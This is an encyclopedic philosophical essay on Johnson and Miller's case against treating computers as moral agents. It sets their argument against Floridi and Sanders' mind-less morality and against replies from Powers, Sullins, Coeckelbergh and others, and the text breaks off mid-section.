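# Johnson and Miller's "Un-making Artificial Moral Agents": the case against treating computers as moral agents, and the replies

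## The proposal the paper answers: moral agents without minds

*Un-making Artificial Moral Agents*, by Deborah G. Johnson and Keith W. Miller, appeared in volume 10 of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in September 2008. Johnson is a philosopher whose *Computer Ethics* (1985) was one of the first textbooks in that field, according to the biography in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021); Miller is a computer scientist. They argue that people should not treat computer systems as moral agents in their own right, however independently the systems seem to operate. Every such system stays tied to the people who design, deploy and use it, and leaving those people out of a description hides who is responsible for what the system does.

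Johnson and Miller were responding to a proposal made four years earlier by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a piece of software can be a moral agent without having a mind. Johnson and Miller call that work "seminal". According to *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, philosophers have increasingly separated moral agency from moral responsibility since then, and so dropped consciousness from the requirements for agency.

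In this debate, a moral agent is something whose actions one can judge morally right or wrong as its own. The dispute is over what else moral agency requires, such as a mind, free will, or the capacity to deserve blame. A moral patient is something one can wrong or benefit in a way that matters morally. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn is a patient but not yet an agent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual shorthand that agents have responsibilities and patients have rights. Floridi and Sanders keep the distinction but deny that every moral agent has responsibilities.

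The phrase "artificial moral agent" has two uses. Some writers mean a machine that really is a moral agent. Others mean only a machine that can make moral judgments and act on them. An engineer can try to build the second kind without believing that the machine's actions are morally its own. A sociotechnical system is a device together with the people, practices and institutions that make it, run it and give it its use. On this wider view, a spam filter includes the engineers who tune it, the company that sells it and the users who mark messages as junk.

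### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders begin from what they see as an imbalance in ethics. Since the 1960s, environmental philosophers have steadily widened the class of moral patients to animals and beyond, while the class of moral agents has hardly grown. Ethicists sometimes count companies and governments as moral agents, but usually on the understanding that the real agents are the people inside them. Software has begun to do good and harm with little human direction. Whether it counts as a moral agent depends on what an agent is, and there is no agreed definition.

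They get around the disagreement by requiring anyone who calls something an agent to state first what they are observing, which replaces the search for a definition that holds in every context. A level of abstraction is the set of features one chooses to observe when describing a system. Formally, it is a finite, non-empty set of "observables". Each observable is a variable with a declared range of values and a statement of which feature of the system it stands for.

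In one of their illustrations, three people are talking about the same object. Anne mentions its anti-theft device, the garage where it is kept at night and its single previous owner. Ben mentions a replacement engine, new paint and worn leather. Carole mentions fuel consumption, market value and the price of spare parts. They are probably talking about a car, and each describes it correctly but at a different level, Anne as an owner would, Ben as a mechanic and Carole as an insurer. A buyer who considered everything on both Anne's and Ben's lists would be working at a lower, more concrete level than either of them.

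*A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* applies the idea to a sociable robot. An ordinary user observes the robot's behaviour, shape and voice. Its developer also observes how it represents knowledge and selects actions. If the two disagree about whether the robot is an agent, they may be looking at different features rather than holding different theories of agency.

Floridi and Sanders deny that the method of abstraction lets people call anything whatever they like, because levels can be compared, and some are more informative, more coherent or better at explaining the data than others. Their approach has a precedent in Alan Turing, who in 1950 declined to define intelligence and instead asked whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In a separate report, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend the method as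 an epistemological one. They treat levels as part of how people study a system, without claiming that the world itself comes in layers. A critic of their 2004 proposal about moral agents therefore has to show that the level it uses is the wrong one for moral questions.

### Three criteria for an agent

At a very high level of abstraction, an agent is anything that starts a change in its surroundings. An earthquake passes that test, so the test is too loose. Floridi and Sanders add three criteria, each of which an observer must apply at a stated level:

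- interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by a change of state;
- autonomy: the system can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: the system can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

The state of a system is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and a transition rule takes the system from one state to the next. Moral philosophers generally use "autonomy" to mean that a person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains. Floridi and Sanders use the word in a thinner sense, in which a swinging pendulum is autonomous. They exclude the pendulum because it is not adaptable, since it never alters the rule of its own swing.

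Their fullest example is Menace, a device made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie described it in 1961. It has some 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, and the beads in each box stand for the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace made. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two, and after a win, with four. If a box starts with one bead for each of four moves, each move has a 1 in 4 chance of being drawn. The chosen move's chance next time is 4 in 7 if it led to a win and zero if it led to a loss. After enough games, Menace no longer loses.

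Is it an agent? The answer changes with the level.

| Level | What one observes | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The moves and result of one game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | A long run of games and results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole system | The games, the beads and the written rules | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who watches a single game cannot see Menace learn, but over hundreds of games the pattern of play changes, and at that level Menace meets all three criteria. An observer who looks inside the boxes sees a fixed rule operating on a changing stock of beads. The same holds for machine learning in general. Once the observer counts a program's stored parameters as part of its state, the program follows a fixed rule and no longer counts as adaptable.

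Floridi and Sanders accept this result, but reply that people who use commercial software cannot read its code. The appropriate level for these users therefore leaves the code out, and at that level the software is an agent. This reply is open to objection because the software's designers can usually read the code. Miller pressed the objection in a companion paper with Frances Grodzinsky and Marty Wolf, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008). They used levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents, and asked whether a program that changes its own programming could ever become so autonomous that its original designer was no longer responsible for it.

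### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of a "morally qualifiable" action, meaning an action that can cause moral good or evil.

They test the condition with a thought experiment. A viewer watches a hospital ward through a security camera. Two entities, H and W, record a patient's condition, adjust the room's temperature and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. Both are interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Then H kills the patient, or W cures her. One is human and the other is software, but the viewer can't tell which is which from the footage. They argue that if the human counts as a moral agent on this evidence, the software does too.

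*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* sets out the reasoning in a few short steps. It is hard to deny that some software is, at some level, interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and it is equally plain that software can cause good and harm. The contestable step is the definition, which says that the capacity to cause good or evil is enough to make an agent a moral agent. An earthquake also kills people, and on this account H differs from it only in meeting the three criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

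Floridi and Sanders anticipate the objection that artificial agents lack goals, freedom or mental states. They reply that one can add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, and H and W will both still pass. They argue that the software has freedom because it could have acted differently, since its behaviour was not fixed in advance at the level in question. As for mental states, they say an observer has no sure access to these even in other people. They think only one objection has real force, that nobody can hold software responsible, and they answer it by separating responsibility from accountability.

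### Morality as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders distinguish good artificial agents from bad ones by treating morality as a threshold on the observables. A threshold function takes the current values of all the observables and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a limit for that value, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if the value never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil if some action of the agent pushes it over.

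One of their examples is a spam filter. Let *b* be the number of genuine messages that the filter blocks in a day, *s* the number of junk messages that it lets through, and *n* the total number of messages. The threshold function can then be the share of mistakes, (*b* + *s*) / *n*, with a tolerance of 2 per cent. (All the figures here are illustrative.) On Monday the filter handles 1,000 messages, blocks 8 genuine ones and lets 7 junk ones through. The function returns 15/1,000, or 1.5 per cent, which is within the limit. On Tuesday it handles another 1,000, blocks 12 genuine ones and lets 18 junk ones through. The function returns 3 per cent, and because one breach is enough, the filter now counts as morally evil.

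Suppose instead that a lost genuine message matters ten times as much as a piece of junk in the inbox. The function becomes (10*b* + *s*) / *n*, and Monday's score rises from 1.5 to 8.7 per cent. With the tolerance still at 2 per cent, the filter was already bad on Monday, though its behaviour was the same. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that human beings set the tolerance by ethical judgment, and choosing the function seems to require ethical judgment too. The method offers a precise way to apply a moral standard once people have supplied one.

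In *Artificial Evil* (2001), Floridi and Sanders looked for a category between moral evil, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease, for the harm that autonomous software does. There they counted a filter's action as bad if it misfiled any message. But a filter that learns has to make some mistakes, so in their 2004 paper they preferred to set the threshold at a fixed percentage of misfiled messages. Other cases need other functions. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, the function could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. Floridi and Sanders concede that for companies and human beings, most of the relevant thresholds have no formula and rest on some form of consensus.

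### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for an act if it is the source of the act and the act is morally good or bad. An agent can be accountable without being responsible, because responsibility also requires that the agent had the right intentions and understanding, so that it deserves praise or blame.

Floridi and Sanders use dogs as their main example. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried person is the source of a good act, even though the search is a game to the dog and nobody supposes that it grasps the moral importance of saving a life. A dog can also damage property, and its owner will then correct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the position by saying that people identify dogs as sources of moral action, and correct or punish them, without holding them morally responsible. Small children are a similar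 case, since parents judge and guide their behaviour long before the children can answer for it. Oedipus is another, since he killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both. Floridi and Sanders conclude that much of moral practice concerns the sources of good and evil, and goes on whether or not anyone deserves blame.

The comparison with dogs is reasonable up to a point, but Floridi and Sanders do not dwell on the owner's role. When a dog bites a stranger, people correct the dog and then ask who owns it.

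The practical case for separating accountability from responsibility comes from how people produce software. Large teams write it, managers' decisions may matter as much as programmers', and much of the code comes off the shelf from sources that nobody can fully check. Programs generate other programs, and programs that run side by side affect one another in ways that no one foresaw. The search for a guilty human may therefore fail, a difficulty that later writers call the responsibility gap. If accountability is a separate notion, Floridi and Sanders write, "we are less likely to assign responsibility at any cost".

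They propose instead to deal with the software directly, through a scale of sanctions modelled on those for people: monitor and modify the program, cut it off from the rest of the network or, as a last resort, delete it without a backup. Anti-virus software already does much the same when it repairs, quarantines or deletes a file. They do not regard these measures as punishment. They also go through the 1992 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and find that fifteen of its sixteen rules of conduct would make sense as requirements on an artificial agent. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding of computing.

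### What the proposal does not claim

Floridi and Sanders call their subject "mind-less morality" and offer it as a way to set aside questions about whether machines think or feel. The only freedom they require of software is that its behaviour could have gone otherwise, which would not satisfy someone who thinks human beings have a special kind of freedom. They say it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. On their account, HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable for the deaths if it met the three criteria, but it would not be responsible for them.

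They also deny that everything becomes an agent if one picks a convenient level of abstraction. For most objects, they say, no such level exists, and the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall is not subject to moral assessment. Humans also remain responsible on their view. People who create artificial agents, and the environments those agents operate in, have a responsibility of stewardship for what they create, though they say philosophers still need a better account of this responsibility.

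## Johnson and Miller's argument, premise by premise

The argument of Johnson and Miller against this proposal has four steps:

1. People choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, so no level settles by itself what a computer is.
2. Computers that operate independently are still open to more than one interpretation. The dispute over their moral status is therefore a contest over what they shall mean, and nobody can end it by discovering a fact.
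3. A level that leaves out the makers and deployers of a computer system hides the people who decide how it behaves.
4. Where agency and responsibility are at stake, people should therefore describe computers as tethered to those who make and deploy them.

The points about levels of abstraction and interpretation are compatible with every option, including the one Floridi and Sanders prefer. Johnson and Miller's final recommendation depends mostly on the claim that some descriptions hide the people involved.

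One side of the dispute would count some computer systems as moral agents because of how they behave. The other side, which includes Johnson and Miller, studies computers as part of the societies that build and use them. Miller and Larson (2005) had earlier looked at artificial moral agency from a software developer's point of view in *Angels and artifacts*, and thought the philosophical arguments might have consequences for developers and the people affected by computing.

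### What a level of abstraction can settle

Floridi's own example of SmartPaint, from his 2014 restatement of the proposal, shows how much depends on the choice of level. SmartPaint is a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to fracture the structure underneath. An observer who measures only those properties sees them change for no visible reason, so the paint looks autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer also measures the structure, Floridi counts the paint as an agent. If the observer then adds a model of how the paint works, it no longer counts as one, because each change now follows directly from the input. For Johnson and Miller, finding a level at which software is an agent cannot settle whether it is one, since someone still has to justify using that level.

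Floridi replies that a level of abstraction can be right or wrong for a stated purpose. For example, human beings must qualify as moral agents at any level used to analyse moral agency, because they are the standard case. He also denies that leaving something out means forgetting it. People can discuss what is happening in a room without mentioning the oxygen, even though everyone there needs it to survive.

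This reply limits the point about levels but doesn't overturn it. Suppose a program is deleting files across a network. An administrator who has to stop it within a minute needs to know which program it is and what it is doing, but not who wrote it. A court deciding who pays for the damage has to consider who wrote it. Floridi and Sanders mostly have the administrator's purpose in mind, while Johnson and Miller have the court's. Each level suits its purpose, but it is still an open question which purpose the term "moral agent" serves.

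Johnson and Miller also object to judging a system by its function alone. According to Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, they distinguish scientific models from operational ones. Researchers test a scientific model by how accurately it represents the natural world, while an operational model only has to produce a useful result. Tollon's example is a trading bot, which has to make as much profit as possible within certain limits and need not reproduce human thinking. A program that takes over a human task is an operational model, and its success shows only that it does the job. Johnson and Miller compare a traffic light with an officer directing traffic. The two perform the same function but are not morally the same, and treating them as equivalent would reduce morality to functionality.

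The comparison is a weak objection to Floridi and Sanders, because an ordinary traffic light never changes its own rule, so it fails their test of adaptability. A signal that learned from traffic would be a closer case. Floridi could then ask what the officer has that the signal lacks, and why an observer could not add it to the list of observables. Johnson's answer, that the officer has mental states and acts freely, comes from her earlier work and does not follow from the point about levels of abstraction.

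### Computers as an unsettled technology

Interpretive flexibility is a concept from the social study of technology. Noorman (2023) explains in *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* that it covers both how people think of an artifact and how they design it. Because different groups have different goals, they have different standards for what makes a design better or even workable.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker applied the idea to the bicycle in 1984. Victorian high-wheeled bicycles were dangerous, and many people thought it improper for women to ride them. These concerns pushed manufacturers towards a new kind of bicycle. The electronic synthesizer is a later case. In the 1960s Bob Moog and Don Buchla, working separately on opposite coasts of the United States, built instruments from similar components. Moog gave his a keyboard, but Buchla thought a keyboard too ordinary for a new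 source of sound and used devices such as pressure-sensitive touch pads, which did not limit the player to the usual twelve-note scale. Moog's version prevailed. In most such cases the groups involved eventually agree on what the thing is and what it is for, and the flexibility disappears.

Johnson and Miller think the meaning of "artificial agent," as applied to computers that operate independently, is still unsettled, so nobody has to accept the term. They ask "What should we 'make' of them?" rather than whether these computers really are moral agents. "Make" here means both "build" and "interpret," and "un-making" in their title plays on the same two senses.

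Moral status may not be flexible in the way a bicycle is. The groups that argued about bicycles disagreed over purposes and designs, but groups do not seem able to settle by agreement whether a machine has a mind or can suffer. If moral agency depends on facts of that kind, a society could be wrong about whether a machine is a moral agent.

The premise is stronger against Floridi and Sanders, however, because their account of moral agency does not depend on having a mind. Floridi ends his 2014 restatement by arguing that widening the class of moral agents has two real advantages. He says it frees the development of artificial agents from a limiting view, and it ends the regress of looking for a responsible individual whenever something bad happens. These are reasons for adopting a way of speaking, and Johnson and Miller can weigh them against its disadvantages.

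### Who decides, and on what grounds

If the moral status of computers is open to negotiation, society could also decide to grant it. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, gives a reason why it might. People never see into one another's minds, so they praise and blame others by how they appear. Courts must do the same when they ask whether a defendant acted freely. Coeckelbergh proposes judging machines by this standard too. If a robot appears to have the capacities that people expect of a moral agent, they are justified in ascribing "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to it, whatever is going on inside. They could then assign it virtual blame, but not real blame.

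In 2009 this standard led to much the same practical conclusion as tethering. Coeckelbergh thought that current robots did not appear to be moral agents, and that until one did, people should blame the users and designers for bad outcomes. But on his view users and designers are to blame only while machines remain unconvincing, and today's conversational systems are far more convincing than the robots of 2009. He also points out that designers can make a machine appear however they like, which is a serious difficulty for his standard because designers stand to escape blame if the machine is convincing.

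Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, starts from a premise close to Johnson and Miller's and argues against making AI a moral agent. Because societies constantly rebuild both their artifacts and their ethical systems, whether AI should have moral agency is a question about what people ought to do, not something they can discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defines a moral agent as anything that a society holds responsible for its actions. On that definition, a society could make a computer a moral agent, perhaps as a shortcut for working out how to distribute responsibility. Bryson assumes that people may well be able to build machines with the relevant capacities, but she sees no coherent reason to create agents that humans would then have to compete with.

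*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014) also treats the outcome as a human choice. If people come to believe that machines are responsible for their own behaviour, it will be because people decided to trust learning algorithms and abandon the practices that hold people responsible, not because the technology forced them to.

Interpretive flexibility is therefore compatible with both granting and refusing moral agency. Johnson and Miller need a further reason to refuse it, and their reason is what happens to the human beings in the description.

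### The people a description leaves out

Johnson and Miller write of computer technology that "those who decide about its design and adoption have enormous power". The automation of government offices is an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer systems in a number of countries now largely decide on student loans, social benefits and speeding tickets. A police officer can consider the circumstances and let a driver off with a warning, which a speed camera cannot do. Responsibility for such decisions has moved to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into algorithms. Someone who observed only the applications going in and the decisions coming out would not see these people.

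The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A description of the machine alone would identify the source of the harm but leave out the failings of people and organisations. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found errors in the software, but also inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and a poor response to reports of earlier accidents. The case also gives some support to Floridi and Sanders, since Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Johnson and Miller can accept this, because their premise is that a good description includes the people involved, not that one of them must be to blame.

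Floridi can again reply that leaving the creators of artificial agents out of a description does not deny their responsibility, since he gives them a duty of stewardship. The objection is to using the narrow level out of context, to decide who has to answer for what. A description that covers only the machine leaves out who must repair a faulty agent, who must make amends for the harm and who allowed the agent to operate under those conditions.

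### Fixed and modifiable tables

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, bring the designer back into the analysis by comparing two levels of abstraction, the user's view and the designer's. They imagine an artificial agent controlled by a table, and vary how far the agent can change that table. A very simple table might pair situations with actions, for example "if a message comes from a known fraudulent address, block it".

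Grodzinsky and colleagues begin with a table that the agent cannot modify. A user who never sees the table may be impressed by the agent's behaviour, but the designer can see that the behaviour comes from fixed entries. They argue that the designer's view reveals a difference between this agent and a human being. The agent is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

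An agent that can rewrite the whole table is a harder case, because its designer may no longer know what the table contains. Grodzinsky and colleagues suppose that this agent is capable of machine forms of learning and intentionality, which they mark with asterisks, and that it meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They conclude that the designer still retains "strong" moral responsibility. The change from "full" to "strong" seems to allow other people to share that responsibility, such as users whose input shaped the table.

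The designer of the second agent cannot plead ignorance of the table, having chosen to let the program rewrite its own instructions and released it without knowing what they would become. Ignorance is a better excuse when a technology is new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than expected. Worms were then so unfamiliar that one could ask whether the programmer had been negligent, but nobody would accept the excuse today. Tollon, citing the paper on designers, warns that machines could become so autonomous that people can no longer tell whether human error contributed to an outcome. That would make it harder to blame anyone for a mistake in the code, but someone would still have decided to release the program.

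### A language model with a writable memory

The same two views apply to current AI systems. Suppose a shop uses an agent built on a language model to handle refunds. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed while it is in use. Developers can add long-term memory to a basic language model, as *Role Architectures* notes, and here they have added a file of notes that the agent reads before each reply and can write to. The agent also sends reminders without a prompt. On Monday a customer with a bank statement but no receipt asks for a refund, and the agent refuses. The manager tells the agent that a bank statement is good enough, and it stores a note. On Tuesday another customer makes the same request, and the agent grants it.

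The manager sees the agent treat the same request differently after a correction. At this level the agent is adaptable, and it is interactive and autonomous too. An engineer may describe it with a single function:

(*reply*, *new notes*) = *F*(*message*, *old notes*)

The weights are part of *F*. Between Monday and Tuesday the old notes changed but *F* did not, so the agent followed one rule throughout and is not adaptable. Menace, the matchbox player of noughts and crosses, also stopped counting as adaptable when the observer looked inside the boxes. If the model chooses its words partly at random, *F* gives a probability for each possible reply, but *F* is still fixed.

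Even the engineer could agree with the manager by counting the notes as rules, since the note about bank statements is a kind of rule. In his 2014 restatement, Floridi allows that when an agent stores its transition rules as part of its visible state, adaptability may follow from interactivity and autonomy.

A tethered description would add the developers who let the agent write its own notes, the manager who supplied this note and the company that let refunds go out without human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice. Developers can make the user an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer without changing the agent's capabilities or surroundings. If the shop had made its manager an approver, a mistaken note would have done less harm, whether or not the agent counts as adaptable.

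### Tethering and the upbringing of children

Johnson has maintained that people are responsible for what computers do. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* she described robots and AI as "the latest manifestations of human choices" about how to use computer technology. She acknowledged that some systems learn, and that people cannot always understand how these systems reach a decision, but she still wanted to hold humans accountable for the systems' behaviour.

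But human beings have makers too. Parents and teachers form a child's habits, language and values, and the child still grows into a moral agent, so a tether alone does not rule out agency. Companies pose a similar problem, because they act only through people, yet many ethicists hold the company itself accountable. Floridi uses the example of growing up in his 2014 restatement. Guardians answer for a young child, but somewhere between the ages of 16 and 21 most societies begin to treat the child as an adult who answers for his or her own actions. Floridi asks what has changed morally at that point. Unless Johnson and Miller can answer, they cannot explain why a machine could never go through a similar change.

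Johnson and Miller could answer modestly that tethering is a rule about how to describe computers, which makes no claim about what a machine could become. Other people can demand reasons from an adult, accept an apology or impose a punishment, and parents hand over responsibility as the child becomes able to take part in these practices. No comparable practice exists for software, so ending tethering now would shift responsibility from people who can answer for a harm to something that cannot. This answer fits well with interpretive flexibility, but it depends on present arrangements, which a society could change.

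A more ambitious answer is that programming differs from upbringing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a robot's capacities result from engineering and programming, and that this origin undermines the autonomy that moral agency requires. Parents influence a child who already has wants and may later reject what they taught, whereas engineers choose what a system is for. The contrast is weaker for an agent that can rewrite its own table, since its later behaviour depends partly on experience that engineers didn't select. Coeckelbergh makes a related point about even a simple object like a speed bump. A designer can delegate to it the intention of slowing traffic, but unexpected outcomes are always possible, so people cannot trace responsibility to the designer alone.

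*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* combines a tether with a separate test for moral agency. The tether places responsibility with the people who design a system and delegate tasks to it. Moral agency, on the paper's account, requires intentionality, accountability and an understanding of norms, which machines lack. Johnson and Miller could answer the objection about children in the same way, but they would then have to show that computers lack something a grown child has.

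## In what sense a computer can act

Two years before her paper with Miller, Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers have no mental states and form no intentions to act, so they cannot be moral agents on their own. She also argued that they still belong to the moral world, because people build purposes into them.

Her test comes from the philosophy of action, which separates actions from mere behaviour. All behaviour has causes, even a sneeze. An action also has a reason, consisting of what the agent believed, wanted and intended. On the standard account, which Johnson takes over from her work with the philosopher Thomas Powers, behaviour counts as action open to moral judgment if it meets five conditions:

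1. The agent has an internal state consisting of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

One of Johnson's examples of harmful computer behaviour is a signal that turns off a life-support machine. Suppose a hospital's monitoring program misreads a sensor, registers an occupied bed as empty and sends the signal, and the patient dies. Sending the signal is an outward event caused by the program's internal state. It stops the machine and so harms someone who is a patient in both the medical and the moral sense. Johnson grants all of this. She also points out that human brain states are physical, so the fact that a computer's states are all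 physical does not show that it has no real "inside".

If a nurse had switched off the machine, an inquiry would ask for her reasons. She might answer that she believed the bed was empty and wanted to save power. Johnson thinks the program has no such reasons. People may say that it "thought" the bed was empty, but Johnson considers this a metaphor and thinks that stretching the word "mental" to cover such states only blurs the idea of moral agency.

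### Freedom and the intending to act

Johnson puts most weight on the intending to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires. Both think Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun. Only John shoots. The difference is that he formed an intending to act, which Johnson traces to his freedom. She admits such freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

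Some computer systems also behave in ways their programmers cannot predict. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether this resembles human freedom, because people and computers have such different bodies. If so, her conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents is too strong, because nobody can know that they lack the relevant kind of freedom.

The example of John and Jack is also disputable. Many philosophers would say that something in the two men's characters or histories explains why only one fired. They would hold John responsible because he acted on his own reasons, whether or not he could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. On that view, a computer's lack of freedom in Johnson's sense would not count against treating it as an agent. Nor would unpredictability be a reason to treat it as one, since a language model's partly random selection of words is not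 a decision.

### Moral entities

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about or directed at something, which is broader than intending to do something. Johnson thinks that artifacts have intentionality because their designers set them up to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. A search engine, for example, is set up to turn typed words into a list of results, and a user runs it for a purpose of her own. Whenever someone acts with a computer, the action therefore involves the intentionality of the designer, the user and the system.

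Johnson's simplest case is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, and none of them was nearby when it exploded. But the explosion is different from a rockfall, because people made the mine to explode under pressure and chose where to put it. This is why she calls artifacts moral entities but doesn't apply the term to sticks and stones, which nobody designed.

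Johnson extends the point to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She thinks this changes nothing essential, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn" and the people who release it are taking a risk.

Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compared computers with people who act on behalf of others. An accountant who files a client's tax return works towards the client's goals, and her role carries its own duties. Tax-preparation software has a similar relation to its user. The comparison allows people to criticise the software by the standards of the role without assuming that it has a mind. It fits less well when a client asks for a false return. The accountant can refuse, and she is answerable if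 she does not. Software can also reject the request, but on Johnson's account its designers built in that refusal.

### Powers and a computer's own reasons

Powers later went further than Johnson, arguing in *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013) that some future computers could be genuine moral agents. He noted that their joint work had never claimed that computers were. He kept the traditional account of action and tried to show that a computer could satisfy it. He defined a moral agent as anything that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. He assumed that human beings are entirely physical, with no soul or other ingredient that a computer must lack.

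The argument depends on a distinction between external and internal intentionality. External intentional states take a form outside the body, as in a spoken sentence, a map or a tool. The handle of a shovel is "about" the human hand, and a handle that doesn't fit misrepresents the hand. Computers clearly have external intentionality, since the words on a screen mean something to the people who read them. Internal intentional states belong to the agent and cause its behaviour, as a person's beliefs and plans do. Powers thinks a computer could have these too.

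Powers imagines a computer that kills a man named Jones. It contains one representation of where Jones is standing, another that someone is to kill him, and a third that triggers lethal force. Powers says people would be tempted to treat the computer as a moral agent if these states caused the death in the program's normal operation, but not if an electrical surge had flipped the relevant switches.

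One objection is that the programmers put those representations there. John Searle argued in 1980 that computers only manipulate symbols according to rules, and that any meaning the symbols have comes from outside the computer. Powers replies that Searle's point concerns the sentences a computer produces for its users, and leaves open whether its internal states mean anything to the computer itself. He also compares programming to a child's genes and upbringing, which do not stop the child from having its own reasons.

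Powers admits that no one can find a reason by examining a computer's circuits, but he says the same of brains. Suppose a neuroscientist scans a man who has been behaving strangely and explains the behaviour by his brain activity. The scan does not reveal his reasons, which are described in terms of beliefs, desires and plans. Other people know those reasons only from what he says, writes or does. Demanding direct inspection of a computer's reasons would therefore set a standard that no human could meet.

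The comparison removes one objection to computer agency but gives little positive evidence for it. People infer one another's reasons partly because they know their own and have similar bodies and brains. Johnson's remark about different bodies applies here, since the inference is much weaker for a machine. Developers can also train a system to give human-sounding reasons, regardless of what caused its behaviour.

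Powers does not think that agency requires consciousness. A book, he says, has intentional content and is not conscious. This example doesn't settle the dispute, because a book's content is external, and the question is whether anything could have internal intentional states without being conscious. He also largely fails to address Johnson's requirement of freedom. He would require a computer to form intentions, but by intentions he means something like plans, and a plan need not come from the kind of free choice that separates John from Jack.

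### Apparent intention and functional equivalence

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, proposes a less demanding test that builds on Floridi and Sanders's mindless morality. On this test, a robot is a moral agent if it operates without anyone's direct control, if observers can explain its behaviour only by attributing to it an intention to do good or harm, and if its behaviour makes sense only on the assumption that it has a responsibility to someone else. A robot nurse might qualify if it could do a human nurse's job and its programming gave it a grasp of what the health system owes the patient. Its intentions and beliefs would only have to be apparent, since nobody can prove that human beings have anything more than that.

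In a later version of the paper, Sullins considers an argument from Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, representing a good act, or to drop it, representing a bad one. Bringsjord argued that PERI's program determines what it does, and that adding a random element would not give it a free choice. Sullins answers that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human decisions too, so a test that excludes PERI may exclude every human as well. The same answer would apply to Johnson's condition of freedom.

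However, whether a robot appears to have intentions depends on the level of abstraction, as Menace's adaptability did. Sullins asks for a "reasonable" level, which leaves open whether to use the patient's view of the robot nurse or the engineer's. He also compares less capable robots used in police work and war to guard dogs, and assigns most of the praise or blame for them to their owners and operators. He and Johnson largely agree about such machines.

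In a passage that Powers quotes from *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen hold that functional equivalence of behaviour is "all that can possibly matter" for the practical task of designing artificial moral agents. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, call a system "functionally moral" if it can evaluate whether the actions open to it are safe, appropriate and morally acceptable. A hospital program that weighed the danger to a patient before cutting the power would be a modest example. Johnson could accept that such a program is useful and still deny that it acts, because Wallach and Allen's standard fits the weaker, engineering sense of "artificial moral agent".

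Wallach and Allen later came to think that most moral decisions involve consciousness, though in a sense that a computer might satisfy. Their work with Stan Franklin uses LIDA, a computer model of the mind. In LIDA, small programs search the current situation for important features, and thousands of them could look for morally relevant ones. These programs form coalitions that compete for attention. The system broadcasts the winning coalition's information to its other parts, then selects an action. This cycle repeats five to ten times a second. The information is conscious at least in the sense that the whole system can use it, but this leaves open whether the system would feel anything.

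### Does moral agency need consciousness?

Johnson's conditions refer to mental states but not to feeling. However, Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists her 2006 paper among those that seem to presuppose phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent. Others state the requirement explicitly. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts both dogs and people as agents but thinks only people can deliberate on reasons. According to Semler, he holds that deliberation requires consciousness.

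Semler argues that an entity could have the main capacities for moral agency without it:

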